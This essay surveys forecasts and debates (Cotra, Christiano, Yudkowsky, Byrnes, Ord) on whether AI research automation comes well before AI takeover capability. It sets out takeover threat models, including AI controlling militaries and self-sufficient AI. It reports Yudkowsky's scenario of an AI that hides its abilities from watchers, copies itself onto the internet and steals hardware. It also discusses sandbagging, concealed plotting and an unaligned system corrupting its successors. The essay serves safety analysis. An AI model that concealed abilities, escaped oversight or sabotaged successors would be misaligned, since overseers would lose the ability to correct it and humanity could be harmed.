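# Would AI That Automates AI Research and Robot Design Speed Up Progress Before It Could Take Over?

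## The two thresholds and why their order matters

AI systems may become able to design better AI systems and robots without human help, and they may also become able to overpower people. Researchers disagree about which ability will come first, how much time will separate them, and whether automating research and design will make AI able to overpower people sooner. The question has recently become more practical. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies, and add that some observers see this as evidence that full automation is coming.

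AI research automation means AI systems doing the work people now do to develop AI: having ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training and evaluating models. Takeover capability means AI systems being able to disempower humanity irreversibly, whether or not they ever try. Neither is a single event, so forecasts depend heavily on the definition chosen. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take to arrive.

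### When AI can do AI research

Cotra imagines taking the humans away and asks how far output would fall. If nobody could do any farm work tomorrow, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. Cotra guesses that taking away the machinery instead would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive.

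She describes three stages that AI systems can reach in any sector. They reach adequacy when they can keep the work going without humans, however badly. They reach parity when losing them would slow the sector more than losing the humans would, although people may still be better at many important subtasks. They reach supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A human partner doesn't help anyone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar, because the best a human-computer team can do against a computer is draw, with the human deferring on every move.

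An example with invented numbers makes the stages easier to compare. A laboratory's people and AI systems together make 100 units of progress a year.

| Stage | Progress without the people | Progress without the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 60 |
| Parity | 40 | 39 |
| "Full automation" in Cotra's sense | more than 75 | 20 |
| Supremacy | more than 100 | 5 |

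The fourth row comes from a measure Cotra used before she drew up the three stages. AI research is fully automated by this measure if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. People could therefore still make a noticeable difference under "full automation" in this sense.

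Nobody is likely to run the experiment, because a company has no reason to hand over its research when AI systems can barely keep it going. AI systems could therefore reach adequacy without anyone noticing, as Cotra points out. The share of code that AI systems write doesn't show whether they have reached it. Even if they write nearly all of a laboratory's code, they are still short of adequacy if the work would stop once the engineers left.

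AI systems may also be able to do work that they have not yet taken over. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call research automatable when AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might keep their jobs long after that point, because of regulation or because firms are slow to change. Cotra's research stages concern what AI systems could do if people stepped aside, but any speed-up in AI progress depends on how much work the systems actually do. She expects AI companies to close this gap within a couple of years, since they are already trying hard to automate themselves. That is a judgement about how firms behave, and she describes the matter as an open research problem.

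The delay could be longer in AI production, the physical supply chain of chips, chip factories, their equipment, power plants, data centres and the robots that could run them. Cotra applies the same three stages to production, which makes six milestones in all. An AI system may be able to plan the maintenance of a power station but have no robots to carry it out. AI research can produce a better robot design well before enough robots have been built to keep a chip factory running.

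### When AI could take over

Takeover capability also has more than one part. In another essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Such a population would have to repair and eventually replace all its hardware, which is far beyond what present systems can do.

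AI systems may not need to be self-sufficient to disempower humanity. Cotra thinks it plausible that they could seize and keep control while people still did key physical work for them, perhaps under coercion or without knowing whom they served. But AI systems could not kill everyone and survive until they were self-sufficient, because they would still depend on that work.

Cotra prefers to forecast self-sufficiency, partly because people find it hard to agree on what counts as a takeover. That is a reasonable choice for forecasting, but if AI systems could take over before they could survive without humans, counting the years from automated research to self-sufficient AI would overstate the time left before AI could take over. Cotra also warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place.

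Cotra argues that by the time AI systems reach supremacy in AI production, every country would rely on an entirely automated military, and taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that tried. The capability to take over must therefore come earlier, but how much earlier is disputed. It depends partly on what people let AI systems control. The same systems might be able to overpower a society that had put them in charge of its weapons and power grid, but not one that had kept them out. It also depends heavily on whether many separate systems would act together.

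### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The claim that the first threshold leads to something much larger is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) wrote that he believed human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

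"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises imply a better machine, and perhaps a series of them, each designing the next, but they don't show that the improvements will stay as large. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He described how this might fail, with a 10% gain in intelligence leading to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

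Good's reasoning fits steady and shrinking gains equally well, but the two lead to very different results. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% above the starting point.

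Researchers disagree about which case the evidence on AI research supports. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that good ideas generally become harder to find as a field advances and that nobody has given strong reason to think AI is an exception. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from the empirical record that the feedback from better AI could outweigh diminishing returns.

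Even a true intelligence explosion would not necessarily give AI the ability to take over the world. Chalmers points out that many capacities, including this one, may not be self-amplifying. Being better at seizing power does not in itself help a system build a successor that is better still at it. Such a capacity would explode only to the extent that it rises with a self-amplifying one, such as programming skill. Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, which help with AI research benchmarks, and broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. AI systems could therefore improve rapidly at AI research while gaining much less in strategy, persuasion or the handling of physical machines. The distance between the two thresholds depends partly on how closely these abilities rise together.

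### Three feedback loops

Good's argument also leaves out how long each generation takes. The hundredfold gain would take about four years if each of those 49 generations took a month, and 49 years if each took a year. Toby Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to go once round a feedback loop the generation time, and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that modellers have neglected it. AI could feed back into its own progress through three main loops, which have very different generation times.

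In the software feedback loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI without new chips. Ord estimates that designing a better scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and organises its work) takes seconds. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and a fixed model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements. Improving pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months.

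In the chip loop, AI designs better chips or better ways of making them, and the extra compute goes into building and running better AI. A new chip design that suits existing factories is easier to achieve than a new manufacturing method. Ord says it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

In the third loop, AI systems operate robots that mine materials, build factories and power stations, and make more chips and robots. Each round takes at least as long as building and equipping a factory, however capable the designer.

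The software loop can start first because it needs no construction, and the AI systems it produces might then shorten the other two loops. Cotra expects roughly this sequence, in which AI systems become far better at learning and then learn the physical skills that AI production requires. Automated research could make AI capable of takeover sooner in this way, or more directly by producing AI systems that need few robots to overpower people. Ord doubts that any loop can shrink without limit, since each probably has a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

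### What depends on the width of the gap

People measure the gap between AI research parity and takeover capability in two ways: by how much AI systems must improve after reaching parity before they could take over, and by how long that improvement takes. Suppose the improvement would take four years at the pace of human researchers. If automated research ran ten times as fast, it would take under five months. Research automation could therefore come first by a wide margin in capability but only months earlier in calendar time.

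A gap that is long in calendar time would be valuable because AI systems that can do AI research but cannot yet take over could use it to work on safety. This work could include alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), control (preventing harm from systems that may not be aligned) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). People would also have time to watch these systems in use, learn from the harm they did while it was still limited, and change laws and institutions.

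People using this help would face an awkward choice, which Cotra describes in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Checking everything the AI systems produce slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they may give the systems the power to take over. A wide gap between the two thresholds makes the choice easier, because slow, well-checked work can still finish in time.

A narrow gap between the two thresholds would take most of this away. Ord expects that AI improving AI would speed up capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. Each new model would be a larger jump from the one before, leaving little chance to learn from moderately capable systems. He adds that a single unaligned AI system could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. This could happen before any AI was capable of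 takeover, because a system much too weak to overpower anyone might do it if people had trusted it with the research.

There are three views of the gap. Cotra expects AI systems to improve continuously at AI research, so that they transform the field well before any of them could take over. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the same view in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky expects a leap at some high enough level, like the one from earlier hominids to humans, which would make the gap too short to use or even put takeover capability first. On the third view, automating AI research would not speed progress much. One possible reason is that ideas keep getting harder to find, as Thorstad argues. Another is that the outside world sets a speed limit, because AI systems must encounter failures in real use to learn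 from them, and that takes time. Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss this second reason, which is Narayanan's idea, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

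## The view that research automation comes well before takeover capability

People who hold this view expect AI systems to become useful at research gradually, and well before any of them could overpower humanity. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, explained the reasoning in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay listing his reasons for expecting advanced AI to be lethal.

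Christiano agrees with much of that essay. He thinks AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the period before such a takeover, when he expects AI to be far more useful than Yudkowsky does.

### Why research would come first

Christiano expects AI systems to do AI research and development the way people do, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks they will contribute a little at first and eventually enough to double the pace of AI research. He writes that being smart enough to improve itself "is not a crucial threshold" for an AI system, because systems will get better at this gradually. An assistant that saves each researcher an hour a week already helps to improve AI.

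In the opposite view, a system passes some critical point and then improves itself so fast that it becomes overwhelmingly powerful before AI has made superhuman contributions to any other field. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky expects something like this, and calls the expectation mostly unjustified.

Weaker systems might hide useful abilities. Yudkowsky often imagines AI systems that avoid major technical contributions because they are waiting for a chance to cause trouble later. Christiano's answer relies on stochastic gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers to improve its score. If developers keep rewarding impressive results, a model that could produce one but holds back will score worse, and training will push it away from holding back. So before any system can design molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale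 of molecules, which Yudkowsky often gives as a means of takeover), Christiano is sure that people will have seen systems do something slightly less impressive.

This pressure applies only to the tasks developers train for. If they train a model heavily on programming, where data are plentiful, and then use it in a field with little data and hardly any further training, it could deliberately do badly there without ever having been penalized for it. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for AI research, which companies have strong reasons to train for. It is weaker for some of the skills a takeover might need, so people could watch a system's research ability grow and still underestimate what it could do elsewhere.

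Christiano argues that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can probably also greatly speed up alignment research. He accepts that this doesn't remove the problem, since if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AI systems will. But he thinks faster AI research doesn't by itself quickly put humanity in lethal danger, because AI would speed up progress in alignment as well as in capabilities.

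The AI company Anthropic may already have reached the doubling. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), by Luisa Rodriguez, describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal data by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

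Christiano's argument predicts that AI able to double the pace of AI research should also greatly help safety research. There is some evidence that AI helps. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt describes trying to automate small experimental safety projects early in the year. His system completed pieces of relatively straightforward work that might have taken a person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was poor judgement. The AI systems made somewhat bad choices, or judged something to be good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work.

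The same post gives a reason to doubt that AI will speed up capability and alignment research equally. Greenblatt estimates that, at a 50% success rate, AI systems can complete software tasks around 20 times as long as those they can complete in METR's task set, provided the tasks are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Developers can more easily train models on such tasks, and the models can use tests to correct their work as they go. If improvements in capability are easier to score than improvements in alignment, AI could double the pace of capability research while helping alignment research much less.

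It is unclear how large that difference would be. Greenblatt points out that research at AI companies also often needs expensive experiments or good judgement. Christiano believes checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, so people could use alignment research they couldn't have done themselves. But he also expects that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment. Commercial pressure would then do less to expose bad alignment research than to expose bad products.

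Christiano says that by the time some AI system can decisively overpower humans with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have radically advanced human research or have killed people "in more boring ways". The second possibility is itself a takeover, by systems less capable than the ones Yudkowsky describes. Gradual progress makes it likely that AI will help substantially with research before it could defeat humanity through technical superiority alone, but it doesn't rule out an easier route to power that opens before AI research is fully automated.

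Christiano gave a separate reason for thinking that route would open late in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He imagines a world in which machines do virtually all the important intellectual work, as if there were ten bad employees for every human being. Unless people are very careful, AI systems will also be running most of the militaries that matter. People could not easily take the work back, because they would have no comparably efficient alternative and the systems would be strong enough to stop them. On this account, takeover becomes possible largely because people have handed over so much work, and they would have little reason to do that before AI was good at a very wide range of it. If an army put AI in charge of its weapons early, however, takeover could become possible before AI automated research.

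### How a wide gap can be a short one

In the same interview, Christiano guessed that the later part of this process, from AI systems that have effectively doubled human productivity to ones that have made human labour obsolete, would take about three years, with a likely range of one to five. He thought this estimate was relatively long among people who study alignment risk, and guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the transition taking only a month.

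These milestones don't match the two thresholds exactly. Doubling productivity across the economy is a broader achievement than parity in AI research, and AI systems might be able to take over before they made all human labour obsolete. The estimate still indicates how quickly Christiano expected AI to move from helping people to replacing them.

He reasoned that the cost of getting an AI system to do a given task halves roughly every year, through better hardware or software. At present this changes little. Even in a self-driving car, the neural network is a small part of the cost, so running twice as many networks doesn't produce twice as much transport. But once AI systems can stand in for human workers, having twice as many of them is more like having twice as many people.

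A simple calculation shows how this leads to a figure of a few years. Suppose AI systems already do as much work as people, and the same money buys twice as much AI labour every year. After three years, the AI systems do eight times as much work as people, whose share of the total has fallen from a half to a ninth. After five years, that share is about 3%. The calculation overstates the speed of the change by assuming that AI can replace people in every task, but understates it by ignoring any effect of AI on how quickly AI itself gets cheaper. Christiano accepted that bottlenecks would stop output from doubling with every doubling of AI labour, but he doubted there were enough of them to prevent massive effects within years.

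In his 2022 reply, he thinks it quite possible that people would bring an AI coup forward by giving AI systems control of killer robots, but he puts the difference in timing between "killer robots everywhere, AI controls everything" and "AI only involved in R&D" at less than a year. If he is right, keeping AI systems out of weapons and confining them to research would delay a takeover by months. That is a large concession, because AI systems confined to research are supposed to make the gap useful.

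The concession is consistent with Christiano's belief that there are many levels of capability between useful AI and overwhelming AI, because AI systems could pass through all of them quickly if they were doing the research themselves. In the interview with Filan, he said there may not be much calendar time between now and a world in which something extraordinary happens every month, but that a great deal of thinking would happen in between, most of it by AI.

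In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper make the same point about a single company. They write that once a laboratory has trained AI that can fully replace its human employees, it can multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and that if those AI systems work on AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Progress wouldn't be 100,000 times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. But a 20-fold speed-up would be enough to fit two decades of progress at the human pace into a year.

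### Cotra's sequence

Cotra's stages give this view a more detailed timetable. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2026, she says AI systems seem very close to adequacy in AI research, the point at which they could barely keep the work going without humans, but she doesn't think they have reached it. She expects that if giant teams of AI agents replaced everyone doing AI research and engineering, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, though, and thinks tens of thousands of agents writing "horrendous slop code" might advance AI research a little over several years.

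She expects adequacy within the next couple of years and thinks parity, when AI systems would matter more to the research than people, could follow a couple of years later. The field would then effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks the resulting acceleration would bring supremacy, the point at which people only get in the way, within another year, for a total of about five years. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, an unsigned web summary of Greenblatt's post, gives her date for research parity as early 2030, which is consistent with these intervals.

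Production is the next stage in Cotra's sequence. She expects the AI systems that emerge from this process to need orders of magnitude less data than today's to learn a new skill, so they could learn to operate robots, mine ore, do electrical engineering and make semiconductors. After that, she thinks, getting from adequacy to supremacy in AI production would mainly require using AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. This stage has the least evidence behind it of any in her sequence, because it relies on a learning ability that no present system has. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about whether it will happen at all. Lee believes AI may never be able to sustain itself without people.

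At the last stage, production supremacy, AI would do better without human help at any physical task whose success an outsider could judge, from mining ore to blowing something up. Cotra thinks takeover would be trivial at this stage, which she places well after AI becomes barely self-sufficient. The time from research parity to production supremacy is therefore an upper limit on the gap between research automation and takeover capability.

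Her forecasts for a single year suggest the gap could be narrow. In January 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research and development by the end of the year, 5% for AI that outperforms top human experts, 2.5% for self-sufficient AI and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. The falling odds match the order she expects. But if self-sufficient AI can only come after near-full automation of research, her figures imply that if automation arrived by the end of 2026, there would be a one in four chance of self-sufficient AI by then too. The 0.5% figure is harder to read as a forecast of capability, because AI systems that could take over might not try.

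In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra says that her January forecasts for software engineering already feel much too conservative. After METR, where she now works, reported on Anthropic, she commented that the company appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic sets that threshold at two years of progress in one.

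Doubling the pace of research is still far from parity. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing the AI would leave it at 1.2 times the old speed, a loss of 40%. Removing the staff would probably slow it far more, if Cotra is right that agents on their own would soon get stuck. So the period in which AI could speed up alignment research, as Christiano predicted, may begin well before research parity. An earlier start would give safety work more time, but it would also mean that part of that time has already passed.

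### Whether anyone could stop partway

People who hold this view hope to use AI systems that are good at research but not yet dangerous. Gradual progress would produce such systems, but people might not be able to keep AI at that level for as long as the safety work requires.

A smooth curve can still be very steep. Suppose AI capability is *x* and grows at a rate equal to its square, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x*². The solution is *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is a fixed date. Capability never jumps, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and the one after that three months. Real AI capability could follow only part of this curve, because the curve reaches infinity at *T*. But on that part, a developer would spend the least time at the highest levels, where AI systems would be most helpful with safety.

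Progress could also speed up abruptly without any jump in capability. Suppose researchers find a way of building AI that is much better suited to improving itself, and the growth rate becomes 4*x*². When they switch to the new method, their best system is no more capable than it was the day before, but it improves four times as fast, and the time left before *T* falls to a quarter. People who had watched years of steady progress and planned for another year would have three months. Christiano expects AI to get better at improving itself only gradually, which would make such a switch unlikely, but nobody can tell from a smooth record alone whether one is coming.

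Staying at the useful level would also mean not using the systems for capabilities research, their most obvious use. An AI system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research as well, and a company that used it only for alignment would expect its competitors to use theirs for both. In the 2022 reply, Christiano calls "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem, which needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. He also doesn't expect a strong consensus that AI systems are catastrophically risky until they already pose a meaningful risk each year. People could therefore pass the right stopping point while they still disagree about whether they have reached it.

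Even a long stop would help only if what people learned from weaker systems held for stronger ones. Yudkowsky thinks it mostly won't, for reasons that are part of his wider argument for a sudden leap. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, when failure would be irreversible, but he thinks they can learn something beforehand. Researchers can study, in systems too weak to do much harm, how a model might change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He also thinks methods that work on weak systems don't have to carry over to far stronger ones in a single leap, because developers can keep training a model as its intelligence gradually rises. That is a good reply as long as each step is small. It is less convincing if automated research makes the steps larger or leaves too little time to examine one system before building the next.

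The view doesn't strictly require AI development to stop. Yudkowsky has argued that people would need an aligned AI to perform some "pivotal act", such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous systems. Christiano thinks this is misguided, because aligned AI systems could lower the risk through many smaller contributions. They could advance alignment research, show convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI would be, and take up opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise have used to grow. All of this could happen while capabilities were still rising, but safety work would then have to keep pace with increasingly dangerous systems, and people would have to trust each generation of AI enough to use it to make the next one safe.

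Christiano himself now thinks there is very little time. In 2021 he told Filan that there was a 5% to 10% chance of AI making most human work much faster within ten years, and perhaps a 50% chance within forty. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with Patel from the GPT-4 period, he put the chance of advanced AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By late 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The forecasts concern different milestones, but that doesn't explain such a large change. He now calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

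## The view that the gap is too short to use, or runs the other way

Gradual progress can still leave very little time, as in Christiano's recent forecasts. Some researchers never expected a usable gap between automated research and takeover capability, for quite different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks AI may jump in ability and then improve itself faster than people can respond. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a new and far cheaper kind of system to overtake today's. A separate argument is that organisations change slowly, so AI systems might become able to take over while people are still doing most of the research.

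### Why Yudkowsky expects a jump

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly weaker AI system will come before an extremely powerful one, but he disputes that the weaker system will have nearly as much effect. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he gave the example of the first nuclear reactor. An hour before the reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced hardly any power.

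A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 99% as large as the one before, about 43 neutrons are left after 1,000 generations. If each generation is 101% as large instead, there are about 21 billion. Adding a little more uranium takes the pile from the first case to the second, without any abrupt change in the underlying physics.

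Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same comparison on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "Probably". Their main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, with no special module for engineering. Yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that evolution changes only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change must have opened up a huge range of abilities at once. AI developers might come across a similar change.

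Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find and sell weaker versions along the way. Yudkowsky answered that AI development does differ from evolution in this way, but that this doesn't mean its results will be smooth.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky the same year, thinks culture caused much of the human jump. Knowledge accumulated quickly once people could learn from one another, and no other species had been able to teach them before then. AI systems, by contrast, learn from human culture from the start. People can also do whatever an AI system can't yet do, so each improvement in AI has less abrupt effects.

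*If Anyone Builds It* accepts part of this. Language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems have always had some knowledge of both. But adding some other missing ability, such as long-term memory or continuous learning, might make a large difference. The comparison with chimpanzees is a good reason to think that thresholds in intelligence can exist, but it's a poor guide to where one might lie for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody knows how close the next one is.

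Self-improvement is one possible threshold. In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched for Christiano, a company uses an AI system to help with a dozen experiments. The company then has the next version work on its own design, and that version produces a system much better at redesigning AI. The developers give this system ten times the computing power. The resulting system is general enough to notice that people are watching, so it hides what it can do and copies itself elsewhere on the internet, where it steals more hardware and keeps improving. Yudkowsky stressed that this was one path among many. He was confident that runaway self-improvement would happen in a system well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but less sure how far below that level it could start.

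An AI system's behaviour could also change suddenly without any jump in ability. A system that could hide only 95% of its plotting would have good reason to do nothing, because people would catch it, but it could act once it was certain of hiding everything. Yudkowsky suggested that these two points might be hours apart, and people watching would see a well-behaved system at both. This argument assumes that the system wants power and understands its overseers, but not that it can improve itself.

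Even a developer who noticed the danger and stopped might not gain much time. Yudkowsky expected someone else to build an equally dangerous system three months to two years later. On this account, the usable gap ends when a less careful developer catches up.

### Whether AI could do the hardest research safely

In Cotra's sequence, AI systems transform research well before they can take over. Yudkowsky doubts that the research people most need can come from a system too weak to be dangerous. He thinks the hardest science requires a general ability to model the consequences of actions and search for actions that work. A system with that ability could work out how to manipulate people even if nobody had trained it to, because manipulation is useful for many goals.

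One participant in the 2021 discussions suggested limiting AI to well-specified problems, where people could understand each step before approving it. Yudkowsky thought such systems might be safe but would be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. In his view, a powerful enough system could design molecular machines, but people couldn't tell from the design whether it was safe, and the system might persuade them with a false explanation. He expected that if people developed the machines slowly enough to check everything, someone would use stolen code to build dangerous AI decades before they finished.

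Ngo thought that AI might become very good at science without general intelligence. People at about the 10th percentile of intelligence have general intelligence but rarely contribute to science, and he expected specialised AI to overtake them at research before it became generally intelligent. Because human brains are all very similar, he thought it would be a strange coincidence if specialised AI could surpass those people but had to stop before it reached Einstein's level. Yudkowsky replied that specialised AI would probably stop below the level of an ordinary person. He thought GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could rearrange scientific sentences without doing any science.

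Ngo called that a strong prediction, and it looks wrong if science includes the kind of work Greenblatt automated in early 2026. Yudkowsky could say that this work was mostly straightforward engineering, but the more work he counts as shallow, the more help people can get from AI before it becomes dangerous. Ngo said in 2021 that Yudkowsky's strict idea of real science made it hard to find a test on which they would predict different results.

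Yudkowsky also conceded that an AI could in principle have some of these abilities without the others. He could imagine an AI that was superb at engineering proteins and molecular machines but worse than a person at manipulation, because its developers had asked it not to think much about people. He doubted that a system could be far above humans in every respect without being able to improve itself. AI research is a harder case than protein engineering, because a system that excels at it can help to build a more dangerous successor even if it couldn't itself take over. People would then have until that successor was built.

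### What steady progress says about a jump

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier argues that AI progress has been fast but has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein in almost no time, and Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time in between. She also thinks the book's argument depends on a rapid leap from subhuman to superhuman AI, and says the book barely defends that idea.

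Yudkowsky had already moved somewhat in this direction by 2021. He said the range of ability between ordinary and exceptional people seemed a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional strength to beating the world's best players. Adding computing power had also improved simple systems faster than he had expected, without the systems redesigning themselves. He thought this made it more plausible that people would have AI at interesting levels for a while before runaway self-improvement, though he wasn't sure that having it would help them.

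The record from 2023 to 2026 therefore counts against a quick passage through the human range and, given METR's estimate for Anthropic, against the idea that AI will give researchers little help before it becomes dangerous. But the record doesn't show whether there is a threshold ahead, since a pile of uranium just below the critical point is also stable. Nor does it weaken the argument about concealment, which holds that AI would behave well until the end. Slow economic growth isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's view either, because he expected the world economy to stay on trend until AI killed everyone.

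*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that Yudkowsky and Soares's case for catastrophe doesn't need a sudden leap in capability. The fictional takeover in their book deliberately features AI systems that can't improve themselves much. They call rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but unnecessary, because AI that surpassed people slowly would be just as lethal. The reply compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where everything engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft is relevant but they still get only one attempt. A comment beneath the reply, apparently by Collier, says she doesn't think gradual progress guarantees safety either.

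That reply defends the book's conclusion but gives up a reason for thinking the gap will be short. If AI systems improve gradually and Yudkowsky is right that alignment is extremely hard, people could have years of help from AI and still fail. The gap would exist, and the dispute would be about whether people learned enough during it.

The clearest evidence against a jump would be AI systems that were plainly better than the best human scientists, including at AI research, and then kept improving at a moderate pace for a year or more. But people could observe this only after passing the point Yudkowsky warns about. Weaker evidence could arrive earlier if AI systems began making original discoveries while remaining poor at long-range planning and deception. That would count against his claim that the ability to do hard research and dangerous abilities arrive together.

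### Byrnes's new kind of AI

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but that some other approach will. By superintelligent he means able to work things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. If he is right, a company could automate a lot of research with language models and learn almost nothing about how long the gap will be for the AI that can take over.

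Byrnes offers the human brain as an existence proof. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out knowing very little. Its design has to fit in the human genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with that same design, which wasn't modified for each task. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack and that researchers haven't yet found.

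Cotra expects AI systems to learn the skills of AI production after they have transformed research. Byrnes points out that a person who tries an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within hours, without anyone running a research programme first. He expects brain-like AI to do the same, so it would already be good at controlling robots when it arrived. Somebody would still have to build the robots, but a whole stage of software development would be unnecessary.

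Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could run on something like one consumer gaming chip, and that developers could even train it from scratch on the same hardware. He thinks that once the new approach was clearly promising, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, and 60 could do it in six months. He contrasts this with the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which by his account involves millions of person-years of research to cross the same range.

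Byrnes expects so little remaining work because the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model imitates human writing, so it becomes useful early, but he thinks it then struggles to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to develop its own understanding. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human player was hard, but getting it well beyond that took little extra work. Brain-like AI would therefore look unimpressive until late in its development, and companies would have little reason to use it before then.

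Byrnes puts the calendar time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run could take a system past both points within about a week. AI that could do excellent AI research would appear during this period, but Byrnes thinks it would only shorten an already short transition. He criticises Yudkowsky for emphasising self-improvement so much. Byrnes argues that by the time AI is that good at research, it has the general competence that makes it dangerous, and "the critical and controversial part" has already happened.

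The gap would then be nearly useless for safety work. Byrnes expects that any brain-like system able to help much with alignment could invent superintelligence far more easily, because its developers would already be close to building superintelligence themselves. He also expects AI to be self-sufficient almost as soon as it reaches human level. People would have to prepare before the new approach looked important.

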